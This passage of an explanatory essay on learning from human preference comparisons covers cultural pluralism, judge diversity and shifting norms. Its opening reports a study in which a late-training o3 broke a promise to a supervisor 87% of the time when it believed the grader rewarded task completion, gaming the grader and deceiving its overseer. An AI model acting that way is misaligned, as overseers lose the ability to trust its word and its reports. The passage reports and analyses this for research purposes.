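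In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set claimed the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
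|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed about the scoring, so the 9% alone gives the false impression that it had learned to keep its word.

The tests cover only a narrow range of situations, and on some coding tasks the increase was small or uncertain. Because the graders were programs, the study does not show that human votes have the same effect. But a reward model trained on human votes is also a program that grades. Learning what the grader rewards helps in every subject, while learning a subject's own standard, such as what makes good bread, helps only in that subject. A learner that trains on many subjects therefore has more to gain from learning what its grader rewards.

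### Judges from different countries

Collective knowledge raises a different problem, because a model may serve many communities whose standards conflict. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and had them talk with 21 models in late 2023. Some conversations were about participants' values or controversies in their communities. Participants rated the models' answers, and the researchers used these ratings to rank the models.

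The ranking depended on who was judging. One model fell seven places when the ranking included only participants in Asia, and another rose seven places when it included only those in Africa. Some of this movement is noise, since rankings based on random samples of 100 people also varied a lot. But people also disagreed about answers to the same question, such as whether God exists.

Kirk and colleagues then asked what would happen if 100 people chose one model for everybody. In the US sample, a group of men tended to choose a model that the whole population liked less than the one a representative group chose. A group of white participants chose a model that was slightly better for the population as a whole but worse for everyone who was not white, a difference that the overall average would hide. Americans would choose even the most popular model's answer only 45% of the time if they saw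 it beside answers from three other models picked at random.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, participants chose among answers that the researchers had selected to range from religious and traditional to secular, and from stressing security to stressing self-expression. Participants' choices varied widely within each country. The researchers also tested 21 language models on the same requests in English, and almost all the answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. These answers matched the preferences of only 41% of the participants.

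### Pairs that are too alike

The similarity of a model's answers limits what it can learn from comparisons. Someone who writes to a chatbot about a bereavement may want a reply that draws on their faith. If both answers offer secular comfort, they can only choose the better-phrased one. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time.

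They then tested whether a learner could acquire a standard from such sets. A language model acted as judge and always chose the answer closer to one value, such as tradition. Learners trained on these choices then answered new requests, and the same judge compared their answers with the original model's. When the training answers came from one model, as is usual, the learners won barely more often than chance. Drawing the answers from 21 models did not solve the problem.

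The method behind the researchers' own dataset, Community Alignment, worked better. It has a single model write four answers meant to reflect diverse values. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and trained learners won about 70% to 90% of the comparisons. The judge's standard had not changed, so the earlier failure came from the pairs being compared.

The model could already write traditional answers but seldom did so unless asked. The method would not help with a standard the model had never encountered, because telling it to be diverse could not make it produce the right kind of answer.

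### Weak differences between individuals

HUMAINE seems to contradict these studies. It found that age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the variation in people's judgments. Yet it also found that rankings shifted substantially with age, and that the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models ranked three to four places higher in the US than in the UK.

Nationality can explain little of the variation in individual choices and still change which answer wins in each country. Suppose 55% of Americans and 45% of Britons prefer answer A to answer B. In an evenly mixed group, nationality explains 1% of the variation in individual choices, and knowing it raises the chance of guessing someone's vote from 50% to 55%. But A still wins in the United States and loses in Britain. Prolific gives the same explanation, that small differences in preference are useless for predicting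 one person's vote but add up over thousands of votes.

Small differences also add up over many questions. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla et al., 2026) used the answers of 500 people in India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe to a long survey about their values. A simple program could identify a person's country from their full set of answers 89% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Much of what distinguishes a community may therefore be a pattern across many judgments, each of which also varies widely within the community.

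How much people agree also depends on the subject. HUMAINE's participants lived in two rich English-speaking countries and talked about whatever they liked. People in both countries will mostly agree on whether an answer helps with a tax form, but they have less reason to agree about religion or family duty.

### The case for plural feedback

The philosophers González Barman, Lohse and de Regt argue in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in LLMs* (2025) that developers should collect feedback from a wider range of people because doing so is fairer and produces better knowledge. People in different social positions notice different things. Primatologists, for example, explained social hierarchies mainly by what males did, and recognized the active role of females only when more women entered the field. A diverse group of judges should similarly catch mistakes that a uniform group would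 miss. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to judge answers for InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, and about 89% of those who answered a survey had a university degree.

González Barman and colleagues want developers to recruit more representative judges and to let a diverse panel write their instructions. They also want judges to discuss their disagreements, and developers to try several reward models instead of one, so that averaging doesn't create a "pseudo consensus". They would exclude racist and sexist values, and they suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a boundary, but admit it is hard to say exactly where that boundary lies.

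PRISM supports the concern about narrow groups of judges. But a diverse group doesn't help much if the developer combines its votes into a single score, because that loses minority standards. The proposal to use several reward models is therefore more important than the proposal to improve recruitment, and it depends on knowing which judges belong together.

HUMAINE suggests that demographic categories are a poor guide to how people vote. Prolific sorted votes by the style of judgment behind them. In some votes, one model won on nearly every quality, while in others the voter accepted a weakness in one quality to gain another. For the same two models, the share of wins differed between styles by 25 to 40 percentage points, far more than between demographic groups. The comparison is not quite fair, because Prolific works out the style from the ratings that accompany the vote. Prolific cannot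 yet identify a person's style in advance, so developers can't recruit judges by style.

### Recording the community and the situation

If preference learning mixes up different standards because circumstances go unrecorded, developers could record those circumstances. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with one circumstance, the person's country. They used language models to turn people's survey answers into everyday dilemmas, each with a reply the person would probably prefer and one they would probably reject. They then trained a separate copy of a small language model for each of five countries, gave it new dilemmas, and compared its answers with a profile of that country from a different survey.

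Training reduced the error by between 16% (Japan) and 28% (India). Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced it by at most 6%. In a blind test, people in India and Japan judged the trained model's answers more typical of their country's values than the original model's about 71% of the time. In Brazil the figure was 58%, which could be due to chance.

A country label recovered some of what pooling loses, but most of the error remained. The five trained models also differed much less than the five countries do, keeping only about 18% of the variation between countries. Training that imitated the preferred replies, without using the rejected ones, kept 30%. The dataset contained more information about countries than the models learned with either method.

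The experiment is also an easy test because its preferences came from a survey, and values that people can state to an interviewer are not tacit. Interviewers can ask whether bribery is ever justified, but they would have trouble finding out how bluntly one may turn down a colleague's invitation. Comparisons from people who live in each country could express such rules, but Agarwal and colleagues did not collect any.

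Using country labels also risks stereotyping users. Zhang and colleagues found that people within a country differ widely, so a model that gives every Indian user the typical Indian answer will be wrong for many of them. Some users hold views that developers would refuse to reproduce, such as that men have more right to jobs than women.

Labels for the situation would help too, since the same person may want warmth in one conversation and just the facts in another. But each additional label leaves fewer comparisons of each kind. If a developer sorted Community Alignment's 233,319 comparisons by five countries, 50 kinds of situation and ten years, each combination would have only about 93 on average. The learner would have to draw on comparisons from similar combinations, as the exoskeleton program drew on data from similar walking speeds. This works badly where a small change in the situation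 reverses the norm, such as when a joke that suits a retirement party would be cruel at a redundancy meeting.

### Norms that change after the votes

If comparisons are dated, a developer can give recent ones more weight or project the trend a short way into the future. Without dates, a learner mixes old and new votes, as it mixed the baker's verdicts on everyday and wedding bread, and may learn the opposite of the present norm.

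Dates do not help when attitudes change suddenly after the last comparison. González Barman and colleagues mention wars, which can change how people feel about a country, and pandemics, which can change attitudes to health and government. They warn that a model may keep expressing outdated moral views.

Developers may not notice when this happens, because they usually test a reward model on comparisons held out from the same collection. A model that perfectly reproduces the norms of 2023 will get a perfect score on votes from that year. PRISM's ratings were collected in 2023, and Agarwal and colleagues' dataset draws on surveys from 2017 to 2022.

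A norm can also become unsuitable because people start using a model differently. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, it said that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. Encouragement that suits someone planning a holiday may harm someone deciding whether to leave a marriage, and votes on holiday plans would not have revealed this.

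Widespread use of a model may change the norms it learned from comparisons. Suppose a phrase of condolence wins comparisons because it sounds sincere. Training makes the model use it with millions of grieving people, who learn to recognise it as something chatbots write, so it stops sounding sincere. The judges were right when they voted, but training on their votes made those votes outdated.

If somebody can describe the change, the developer can tell the model to avoid the phrase. But people often sense that a reply has begun to sound false before they can say why. To convey that reaction to the model, developers need new comparisons from people who still take part in the community.
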